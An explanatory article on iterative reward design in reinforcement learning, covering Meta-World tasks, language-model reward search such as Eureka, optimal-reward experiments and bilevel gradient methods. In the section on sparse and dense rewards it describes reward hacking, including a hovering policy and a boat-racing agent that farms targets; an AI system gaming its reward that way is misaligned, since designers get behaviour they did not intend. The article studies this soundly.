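# Iterative reward design: alternating between editing a reward and training a policy

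## What is a reward design loop?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Someone has to write the function that produces these rewards, and the first version rarely leads to the behaviour they intended. The usual remedy is iterative reward design, in which the designer trains a system on the reward function, observes its behaviour, changes the function and trains again.

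Most practitioners seem to work this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% of them had used trial and error for their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same habit in research on self-driving cars. Researchers described their process for eight publications, and in every case they had adjusted the reward by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfying policy. Both samples are small. The practice is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. More recently, researchers have begun using language models to write and revise rewards.

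### States, actions, policies and returns

One example is a task from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. The arm has to press a red button from above. According to *CoRe* (2026), a spring pushes the button back up, so the arm must keep pressing.

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state. In Meta-World, the state is a list of 39 numbers. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the position of the robot's hand, how far the gripper is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the position of the goal. The program then outputs an action. In Meta-World, this is four numbers, three for the direction and distance to move the hand and one for the gripper. The simulator then computes the next state.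 A run of such steps is called an episode.

The standard mathematical description of a task like this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for what happens next. For example, it might include two successive position readings, because one reading does not show whether the hand is rising or falling.

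The reward function assigns a number to each step. If that number depends only on the current state and action (and possibly the next state), the function is a Markov reward. For example, a reward for "the button is down now" is Markov, but a reward for "the button is down for the second time" is Markov only if the state includes a count of presses.

A policy is the rule by which the program chooses actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

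$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step after the start adds about 0.37 to the return, so an early press is worth more than a late one. Many experiments on reward design use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, shifts it slightly towards the actions that led to higher returns than expected, and repeats. The rewards are its only information about which behaviour is better. If the designer wants the arm to move smoothly but smoothness does not change the return, training will not favour smooth movement.

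### What the designer wants, and three things that stand in for it

Discussions of reward design go wrong easily because four different things all get called "the goal".

The designer wants the policy to do something like push the button down and hold it there, without hammering the table or taking a bizarre route, but leaves most of this unwritten.

The fitness, written $F$, is the designer's measure of how good a trained policy is. In experiments it is usually a benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward design methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, scores a Meta-World policy by the fraction of test episodes in which the simulator's success flag comes on during at least one step. Even in this easy case, the measure doesn't fully capture what the designer wants. For example, a policy that pushed the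 button down for an instant and let it spring back would score a success.

The reward is the number that training uses at every step, unlike a fitness, which scores the finished policy. The reward can be the same as the success test, but in Meta-World it normally isn't. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark built from Meta-World tasks, uses the hand-written rewards only in training and evaluates policies with a yes-or-no test of whether an object is within a set distance of its goal.

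The policy comes last, and it depends on the reward, the training algorithm, the number of training steps and chance. If a policy never presses the button, the reward may favour some other behaviour. It is also possible that the highest-return policy under that reward presses the button perfectly, but training never got near it. Both problems give a score of 0%, but they need different fixes.

### Sparse and dense rewards

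The obvious reward for the button task is 1 when the button is down and 0 otherwise. It is faithful, because only a pressed button earns anything, but it is hard to learn from because it is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns nothing. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and may make thousands of attempts without hitting the button. Those attempts all return 0, so PPO has no basis for reinforcing one over another, even if the hand came within a centimetre of the button in some and wandered off the table in others. Booth and colleagues observe that a reward that exactly matches the true task measure is often sparse, and that practitioners rarely train on one.

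They write a dense reward instead, which gives partial credit along the way. For a similar task with a horizontal button, Meta-World's own reward multiplies a term for closeness to the button by a term for pressing it, according to *Residual Reward Models* (2025). Each term stays slightly above zero even when its condition is far from met, so the product still rises a little as the hand approaches an unpressed button. An attempt that comes near the button now scores higher than one that doesn't, which gives training a direction in which to improve.

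Partial credit can also let a policy collect reward without finishing the task. Suppose a cruder reward gives 1 point for every step with the hand beside the button and 100 points for pressing it, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, the hand needs 50 of them to arrive, and there is no discounting. Pressing at once earns 100 points, while hovering until time runs out earns 450. The better the training algorithm, the more reliably it will find the hovering policy. This is called reward hacking. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a real case, in which a boat-racing agent learned to hit the targets placed along the track because they gave more reward than moving on to the finish. Some extra reward terms are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the terms designers adjust by feel are seldom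 of this kind.

Meta-World's history shows how hard it is to get both properties at once. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced rewards with separate parts for reaching, grasping and placing, so that existing algorithms could solve each task. The designers wrote one reward for picking up and placing an object and cut it down to fit the other tasks. McLean and colleagues report that, for some of those tasks, optimising the reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate. The maintainers later wrote 50 mostly new rewards. They wanted PPO to be able to solve every task without visible motion that came from the reward rather than the success criterion. If PPO fell short on a task, they could add constraints to that task's reward until training worked. With the new rewards, PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, given 20 million steps each. So a benchmark's reference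 reward, the polished reward that ships with it, is itself the product of a reward design loop.

Rewards written by language models can also be unlearnable or exploitable. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, on 20 tasks with dexterous robot hands. About 21% of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, and both return and success stayed near zero. With another 10% or so, the policy earned high reward without completing the task. The paper proposes a competing method, so its counts deserve some caution, but they suggest that unlearnable rewards are at least as common as exploitable ones.

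Reward design takes several rounds because reading the code only partly shows whether a particular algorithm can learn from the reward and whether policies nobody has seen yet could exploit it. The designer has to train a policy to find out the rest.

### The five stages

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks the loop into five stages that automated versions mostly share, though their details differ. Training a policy on a fixed reward is the inner loop, and everything that chooses or changes the reward is the outer loop.

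The loop starts with a language model writing one or more candidate reward functions, usually in Python. The model works from a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code. The experimenters hide the reference reward so that the model can't copy it. After the first round, the model also receives the results of earlier candidates.

The next step is to check the candidate reward before training, because training takes a lot of compute and a bug can waste a whole run. A basic check confirms that the code parses, runs for one step in the simulator and returns finite numbers. Some methods send the error message back to the language model so it can repair the code. Others also test the reward's quality before training. CARD, for example, stores episodes from earlier rounds and checks whether the new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. If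 it does not, CARD skips the training and reports the failure.

The remaining candidates go to policy training, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy may start from random parameters or from the best policy so far. This stage produces a record of how the return and the separate terms of the reward changed during training.

The resulting policies are then evaluated. Their returns cannot be compared directly because each candidate reward has its own scale. For example, multiplying a reward by ten gives ten times the return for the same behaviour. Supervised search therefore ranks the candidates by a benchmark score or by the hidden reference reward. Unsupervised search has access to neither, so it needs another source of feedback, such as a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) that rates frames from a video of the robot. The feedback may be a number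 or a remark, such as that the robot lifts the cube to the right height and then drops it.

Finally, the method selects among the candidate rewards and revises them. The simplest rule keeps only the candidate with the highest score. The language model then receives that candidate's code and feedback, and writes the next batch. Other methods keep a population or a tree of candidates. *ROOT* (2026) stores each trained reward as a node with its code, training curves and notes on the policy's behaviour from several camera angles. In each round, it picks one node to build on and a plan that lists which parts of the reward to keep and which faults in the behaviour to fix. ROOT trains every policy from scratch, so only the reward design passes from one node to the next.

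### One round on the button task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka on the button task. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the check. PPO trained a policy on each for one million steps, the equivalent of 2,000 full episodes. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of test episodes, and the worst in none of them.

The task, the algorithm and the amount of training were the same for all eight rewards. Some of the spread may still be luck, since training involves randomness and each reward was used to train only one policy, but a range from 0% to 89% gives the outer loop large differences to select on. The check could not catch the reward behind the 0% policy because it was valid code that ran without error, so the problem showed up only through training.

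Eureka kept the best reward and dropped the other seven. It gave the language model that reward's 89% success rate, along with figures showing how the reward's separate terms, including those named reach, press and center, had changed over training. The success rate alone would show that about one attempt in nine fails, but not why, whereas the figures for each term can suggest a fix. For example, if the reach term climbs early and the press term stays flat, the arm is getting to the button and stopping there, and the press term probably needs more weight or a gentler slope. The model used this feedback to write a revised version of the reward. In the paper's main comparison, a full search runs five rounds of eight candidates, so producing one final reward requires training 40 policies.

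### Three lines of research

Three bodies of work study this process, and they differ mainly in what they take as given. Work on optimal rewards, which goes back to 2009, takes the fitness as known and looks for the reward that yields the policy with the highest expected fitness. That reward may look quite unlike the fitness itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind, and infers from it what the designer might want in situations that never came up. Search with language models, as in Eureka, automates the revision of the reward. Like work on optimal rewards, it mostly assumes that some score or judge can tell a better policy from a worse one. Only inverse reward design treats the true objective as an unknown to infer.

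## Why train an agent on a reward other than the goal itself?

Even when a designer can measure fitness, training an agent on a different reward can lead to higher fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried thousands of rewards on a small simulated task and measured the fitness that each one led to. Many led to higher fitness than the rewards based directly on fitness.

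### The reward design problem

The question they were asking has a compact form:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

$M$ is the environment, a Markov decision process without its reward function. $\mathcal{A}$ is the learner, which includes everything about training that stays fixed while the reward varies, such as the algorithm, its settings, what it can observe and how many steps it gets. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy the learner acquires by training in $M$ on the reward $R$, and $F$ measures that policy's fitness. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and $R^*$ is the one whose trained policies have the highest average fitness (there may be ties).

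This notation comes from Eureka, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The 2009 version differs in two ways. It averages over a distribution of environments, so the best reward has to work well across all of them. It also applies $F$ to the learner's whole history, including its poor early performance. A reward that slowly leads to an excellent policy can therefore score lower than one that quickly leads to a decent policy.

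$R^*$ need not resemble $F$, because the reward affects fitness only through the policy it produces. Let $R_F$ be the fitness-based reward, whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains $R_F$, then $R^*$ does at least as well as $R_F$ by definition. We need experiments to find out whether it does better.

### The hungry-thirsty gridworld

The environment is a 6 × 6 grid. Walls with gaps in them divide it into four 3 × 3 rooms. At the start of each lifetime, the simulator puts food in one random corner and water in another, and leaves them there. The agent can move in four directions (moves sometimes fail), eat or drink. Eating at the food stops its hunger for one step, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Drinking at the water stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average.

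The fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking doesn't add to it directly, but an agent that stays beside the food soon becomes thirsty and can't eat. A good policy therefore has to go back and forth between the food corner and the water corner.

The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, estimating the discounted reward that will follow. After every step, it shifts the entry for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times the highest entry for the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. The entries all start close to zero, and a lifetime lasts 75,000 steps.

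Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so each reward is just four numbers between −1 and 1. They tested 3,240 such rewards, choosing favourable learning and exploration rates for each. Even one lifetime per reward comes to 243 million steps. This was the winner:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
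| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The high values in the bottom row reward eating, as expected. The 1.0 looks odd, but the agent is so rarely in that row's states that the paper omits the row from its analysis of thirst. In the top row, a hungry agent gets 0.04 more per step if it is not thirsty, although not being thirsty does not increase its fitness at that moment.

Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave any improvement. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, but it didn't eat often enough.

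The penalty probably helps because Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. Under a fitness-based reward, the first meal raises the estimated value of eating at the food. A later visit raises the value of stepping into that cell, and so on outwards. The food and water are at least five moves apart, so the estimated value of drinking rises only after these updates reach the water. Thirst also returns before the end of a five-move trip about 40% of the time, which slows learning further. With the thirst penalty, drinking brings a benefit immediately.

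Water is equally useful in every lifetime, so the reward can include its usefulness, but the agent has to learn for itself where the water is because the location changes between lifetimes.

A second result concerns rewards that depend only on hunger. The paper compares "simple" fitness-based rewards, which give a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, with fitness-based rewards that can use any two numbers. The best simple reward did very poorly, even though adding a constant to every reward in an endless task does not change which policy is best. The paper presumes that this happens because the agent's table of action values starts near zero. If each hungry step gives −0.01, the actions the agent has tried soon have negative values, so it moves on to untried ones, which look better. If hunger gives zero, tried and untried actions look much the same until the agent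 happens to find food. If this explanation is right, two rewards with the same optimal policy can give very different results in training.

### The argument from bounded agents

These advantages all come from weaknesses in the learner. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues more generally that a separate reward helps because the agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited memory, planning, exploration or training time.

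To see why, suppose the learner had no such limits and always acquired the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose also that the return under $R_F$ equals the fitness. Then, for every reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R_F))\right] = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Training on $R_F$ gives the policy with the highest fitness, so no other reward can give a better one. Sorg and colleagues state this only as a conjecture, but under these two assumptions it is nearly true by definition.

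Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. If fitness covers the whole lifetime, eventually converging to the best policy isn't enough. Q-learning, for example, converges under standard conditions but can take much of a lifetime to do so. An unbounded learner would also have to explore as efficiently as its knowledge allowed.

The other assumption fails if no reward can express the fitness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) proves that a Markov reward with a suitable discount can express a set of preferences over histories exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The paper covers the case where the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent. The reward may then depend on things that only the designer can observe.

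### Testing the argument in a maze

Sorg and colleagues tested the claim in a 3 × 3 maze made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

In one experiment, the agent could observe the whole maze. It learned a model of how the maze works and used it to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Getting to the next worm can require planning eight steps ahead. An agent that plans only three steps often finds no worm in any of its plans, so all its actions look equally good and it moves at random. The researchers therefore added a second term to the reward:

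$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ set how much each term counts. Repeating an action in the same state earns no bonus after one step and $0.9\beta_c$ after ten. This makes the agent search the maze systematically instead of wandering aimlessly. Because the bonus depends on what the agent did earlier, the reward is not Markov unless the state includes that history.

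The researchers searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth. At depth 0 the agent moves at random whatever the reward, so the weights made no difference. At intermediate depths, the tuned reward did better than rewarding only the worms, and in some cases it improved performance at least as much as planning two steps further would have. At depth 8 or more, rewarding only the worms was already optimal, so the benefit disappeared once planning was no longer limited, as expected from the argument.

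Another experiment removed the limit on planning but hid the worm until the agent was in the same cell. The agent's model also treated the current observation as the complete state, so it kept no record of which corridors the agent had checked since its last meal. These are the results over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials:

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per 1,000 steps |
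|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward for eating | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Unbounded reference agent | – | – | 115.3 |

The agent with the plain reward averaged fewer than two worms per run, far fewer than an agent moving at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's model kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before, so the agent got stuck. The model was just as wrong under the best reward, but the recency bonus was strong enough to keep the agent moving, and it reached about 65% of the reference agent's score. The reference agent couldn't see the hidden worm either, but it kept track of where it had already looked. The main problem was therefore a lack of memory, which the best reward partly made up for.

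The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For the same set-up and weights, Singh and colleagues report that the best reward yields about 409 worms per lifetime of 10,000 steps (41 per 1,000 steps), compared with 61 for random movement and 1.1 for the plain reward. The three rank in the same order as in the table, but the best reward does much worse than it does there.

The researchers also built these mazes to expose particular weaknesses and chose reward terms that they expected to help. But they included one standard problem, Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link arm until its tip rises above a line. Q-learning there uses an approximation instead of a full table, and adding a reward term for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the approximation except the coarsest. So the effect isn't confined to purpose-built mazes, though these results don't show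 how large it is in a modern robotics task. It is probably common, because all agents in practice are bounded in computation, representation or data, as Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

### Why not leave the best policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping can help the learner without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as its closeness to the goal, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run these additions cancel out, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they give no policy an advantage.

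For Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to starting the table with different values, and further learning gradually erases the difference. That can help an agent that learns slowly at first, but not one with a permanent limitation. In the maze with the hidden worm, getting stuck was the best plan under the plain reward, given the agent's faulty model, so a term that leaves the best plan unchanged would leave the agent stuck. Shaping has a similar limit in policy gradient methods such as PPO. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

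### An optimal reward is optimal for a particular learner

Since $\mathcal{A}$ and $M$ both appear in the formula, changing either can change the best reward. Singh and colleagues showed this with a second gridworld, where the food is in two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards under two conditions, using the same learning algorithm in both.

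In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps, and the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps, food appeared only in the second half, and the best reward gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for every other hungry state. Both rewards encourage the agent to open boxes. In the second condition, the agent practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and was ready when the food arrived. The length of the lifetime and the timing of the food changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

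A reward designed for one environment can still help in another if the learner has a similar weakness there. Sorg and colleagues built two more mazes, each with an obstacle that the agent's model could not represent. One had a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. With the plain reward, the agent kept trying to go straight through, and ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps in the dark-room maze and 33.5 in the windy one. They then searched for rewards that could penalise places where the model made poor predictions. The best reward for the dark-room maze raised the rate there to 89.5. With the same reward, the agent ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy maze, almost as many as the 80.6 it ate with the reward tuned for that maze. However, the two mazes were similar, and the learner was the same in both.

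Changing the learner may be a bigger problem. In the maze with the hidden worm, the best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on recency as on eating. An agent that could see the worm and plan a route to it would presumably eat less under that reward, because it would spend time collecting the recency bonus. The same could happen when a designer switches to a stronger algorithm or trains for ten times as long. A result such as "this reward gives 89% success" therefore describes a combination of reward, learner and training budget. Booth and colleagues call this dependence overfitting and treat it as a hazard.

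A designer may have to repeat the search for a good reward whenever the learner changes, and exhaustive search is feasible only for tiny sets of rewards. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with a gradient method that adjusts the reward while the agent learns.

### When the designer is the one with limits

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree that this is good advice for people who write rewards by hand. Their own rewards did contain hints about how to succeed, but they found these rewards through an extensive search that tested each candidate against the fitness. The search produced values that few people would have guessed, such as a thirst penalty of 0.04.

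The optimal reward problem assumes that $F$ measures what the designer wants. The designer deliberately chooses a reward that differs from the goal to make up for the agent's limitations. In inverse reward design, the designer is limited and mistakenly writes a reward that differs from the goal.

Both kinds of difference can occur in one reward. In the button task from Meta-World, partial credit for closeness to the button is there to help the learner, and a learner that explores better needs it less. The designer might also forget to penalise the arm for hammering the table. A better learner does not fix that omission, and is more likely to discover hammering if it is the quickest way to press the button. The fitness may not reveal the problem either, because the designer usually chose it too and may have overlooked the same thing.

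Gupta and colleagues' method addresses part of each problem. The designer supplies a primary reward that specifies the goal and an auxiliary reward with hints about how to reach it. The method then learns how to combine them so that the resulting policy does well on the primary reward. It can reduce the weight of misleading hints to zero and adjust the combined reward to offset certain biases in the learning algorithm. But it cannot correct the primary reward, because it evaluates every combination by that reward.

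## How can reward search be solved as a two-level optimisation problem?

Singh and colleagues could test 3,240 rewards because each one had only four numbers. A reward with ten weights that can each take five values has almost ten million versions, and every version needs at least one training run. Instead, the designer can train a policy on one reward and calculate how the policy's fitness would change if each weight changed slightly. The designer can then adjust all ten weights at once in a direction that raises the fitness.

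This calculation treats reward search as one optimisation problem with another inside it, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem.

### The two levels

Let $\phi$ be the numbers that define the reward, such as the weights on its terms, and let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the expected return of policy $\theta$ under reward $\phi$. The problem is then

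$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\theta^*(\phi)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta, \phi)$$

The inner level trains a policy, and the outer level chooses the reward it is trained on. This is the optimal reward problem with the added assumption that the learner always finds the policy with the highest return.

The reward affects the fitness only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

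$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \frac{dF}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}$$

The first factor is how the fitness changes when the policy changes. Policy gradient methods such as PPO already estimate this kind of quantity. If the fitness is an average score over episodes, they need only the scores of sampled episodes, not a formula for the fitness.

The second factor, how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly, is harder to find. A designer could measure it by changing one weight, training again and comparing the two policies, but ten weights would take ten more training runs, and the randomness of training could easily hide the effect of a small change. Gradient methods calculate this factor instead.

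### Differentiating through a finished training run

When training has succeeded, no small change to the policy raises the return, so the gradient of the return is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(\phi), \phi) = 0$$

If this holds for every $\phi$, the left-hand side has to stay at zero as $\phi$ changes. Changing $\phi$ affects it directly and also by moving $\theta^*$, and the two effects must cancel:

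$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J \,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} + \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J = 0$$

Rearranging gives the implicit gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$$

The term $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$ measures how hard a change in each reward weight pushes on each policy parameter. The Hessian matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J$ measures how sharply the return falls as the policy moves away from its best setting. The same push moves the policy much further in a direction where the return is nearly flat than in one where it falls steeply.

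The formula uses only the final policy, so it doesn't require storing the training run that led to it. The Hessian is difficult to use, though, because it has ten billion entries for a policy with 100,000 parameters. The formula also needs the Hessian's inverse, which often doesn't exist. Suppose a policy keeps a table of scores and uses the softmax function to turn the scores in each state into action probabilities. Adding 1 to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the return is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small penalty on large parameters.

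### Differentiating through a few training steps

A cheaper method gives up on the finished policy and looks at what a single training step does. If the learner starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$, then

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta_0, \phi) \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_1}{d\phi} = \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$$

The inverse no longer appears. The same approach works for several steps, but the program must store each one, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

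The two gradients are closely related. Write $H$ for the Hessian and $I$ for the identity matrix. Near the best policy, differentiating through $k$ steps gives

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{d\phi} \approx \alpha \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} (I + \alpha H)^i \;\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$$

If the steps are small enough, this sum approaches the implicit gradient, $-H^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J$, as $k$ grows. A one-step gradient keeps only the first term, so it ignores how sharply the return curves in each direction.

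That omission can make a harmful change to the reward look like an improvement. Suppose that raising a reward weight pushes two policy parameters upward with equal force, and that fitness rises by 2 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. After one training step, both parameters have moved equally far, so fitness has risen. But if the return has a tenth of the curvature in the second direction, full training moves the second parameter ten times as far as the first, and fitness falls.

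### A worked example

Let the policy and the reward each be a single number, with

$$J = \phi\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = -(\theta - 2)^2$$

The designer wants $\theta = 2$. The gradient of the return is $\phi - \theta$, so a fully trained agent ends at $\theta = \phi$, which means $d\theta^*/d\phi = 1$. The implicit gradient formula also gives 1, because the Hessian is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1. The best reward for this agent is $\phi = 2$, which gives the maximum fitness of 0.

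An agent that starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes a single step of size 0.5 reaches $\theta = \phi/2$, so it needs $\phi = 4$ to arrive at 2. The table shows how the best reward changes with the amount of training, and what happens if the designer later gives that reward to a fully trained agent.

| Training steps | Policy reached | Best $\phi$ | Fitness if a fully trained agent gets this $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
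| 1 | $0.5\phi$ | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | $0.75\phi$ | 2.67 | −0.44 |
| 3 | $0.875\phi$ | 2.29 | −0.08 |
| Until it converges | $\phi$ | 2 | 0 |

With $\phi = 4$, the fully trained agent overshoots to $\theta = 4$ and has a fitness of −4, the same as an untrained agent at $\theta = 0$. The reward was exaggerated to suit a learner that stops early, so it does harm when the learner trains for longer. The opposite mistake does less harm here, since an agent that takes one step with $\phi = 2$ reaches $\theta = 1$ and a fitness of −1.

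The mismatch arises because the one-step agent resets to $\theta = 0$ for every new reward. Many online methods instead continue training from the current policy. In this example, alternating one policy step with one modest reward step then brings both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to 2. The reward stops changing only when $\theta = 2$, and the policy stays there only if $\phi = 2$. One-step gradients are therefore less short-sighted in continuous training than the table might suggest, although with many parameters they can still converge to the wrong reward.

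### Gradient methods

Sorg, Lewis and Singh's online gradient method from 2010 adjusts the reward without a separate inner problem. Their agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with the planned values. Because those values depend on the reward weights, the weights act as the policy's parameters, and a standard policy gradient method can adjust them to raise the fitness. The method has a convergence guarantee, and in experiments it improved the rewards of agents with several kinds of limitation. But it requires an agent that plans with its reward, because editing the reward does not change a neural network policy that has already finished training.

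Zheng, Oh and Singh's 2018 method handles learners of that kind by differentiating through a training step. It adds a learned "intrinsic" reward to the task's own reward, and the policy takes one gradient step on the sum. The method then calculates how that step depended on the intrinsic reward, and adjusts the intrinsic reward so that the next step leads to a higher return on the original task. On Atari games and simulated robots, this improved standard learners in most domains but not all.

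Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that the method can stall when rewards are extremely sparse, because the outer gradient can't be estimated if the policy never earns any of the task's own reward. Small misleading rewards can also cause trouble. In one of Devidze's tests, the agent had to pick up the right key out of ten and carry it to a goal, but could also earn 0.01 at the goal without the right key. A variant of Zheng, Oh and Singh's method did worse in this test than training on the original reward alone. This is only indirect evidence against the 2018 method, because Devidze's variant computed its updates differently. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states to a learned reward gave the best results in the test, presumably because it kept the agent looking for a reward larger than 0.01.

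BARFI, Gupta and colleagues' method for combining a primary reward with a designer's hints, uses the implicit gradient. It runs the inner loop until the policy has more or less settled. It avoids building the Hessian by truncating the sum above and computing only the Hessian's products with particular vectors, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. To shorten the next inner loop, BARFI starts it from the previous policy.

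BARFI also tunes the discount factor used in training and penalises high values. A low discount factor makes the learner short-sighted, so the method favours rewards that lead even a short-sighted learner to good behaviour. This is a better test of a reward than density, because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense but doesn't indicate where the goal is.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with hints of different quality. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, and the hints rewarded it for copying either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One set of hints rewarded this rocking strategy and the other rewarded high speed, which is only loosely related to success.

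| How the rewards were combined | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, partly useful hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. It scored slightly lower than simple addition when the CartPole hints were good but, unlike simple addition, it did not collapse when they were bad. The results for shaping look reversed because the hints here depend on the agent's actions, and the usual guarantee covers only potentials that depend on states. If the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every good action and $\gamma = 0.99$, two good actions in a row produce a shaping term of $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, so consistently good behaviour earns a small penalty.

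BARFI also worked on a larger problem, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, whose reward combines forward movement with a penalty for effort. When the researchers made the penalty four times larger, BARFI kept learning but the ordinary methods stopped. A version that differentiated through the recorded training steps also learned, but its memory and computing needs grew with every step, and Gupta and colleagues do not recommend it.

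### Search without gradients

All of these methods adjust numbers in a reward whose form the designer has already chosen. They can increase the weight on a term for closeness to the button, but they can't add a term for smooth movement.

Genetic programming can also change the reward's form. It stores each reward as a formula, trains a policy on it, keeps the formulas that led to the highest-scoring policies, and produces new formulas by altering those or swapping parts between them. Another approach, from AutoRL, treats reward weights like any other training setting and tests many combinations in parallel. Both approaches use only a final score for each policy, so they work with any learner and with rewards that contain abrupt if-then rules. But they require at least one training run for every candidate.

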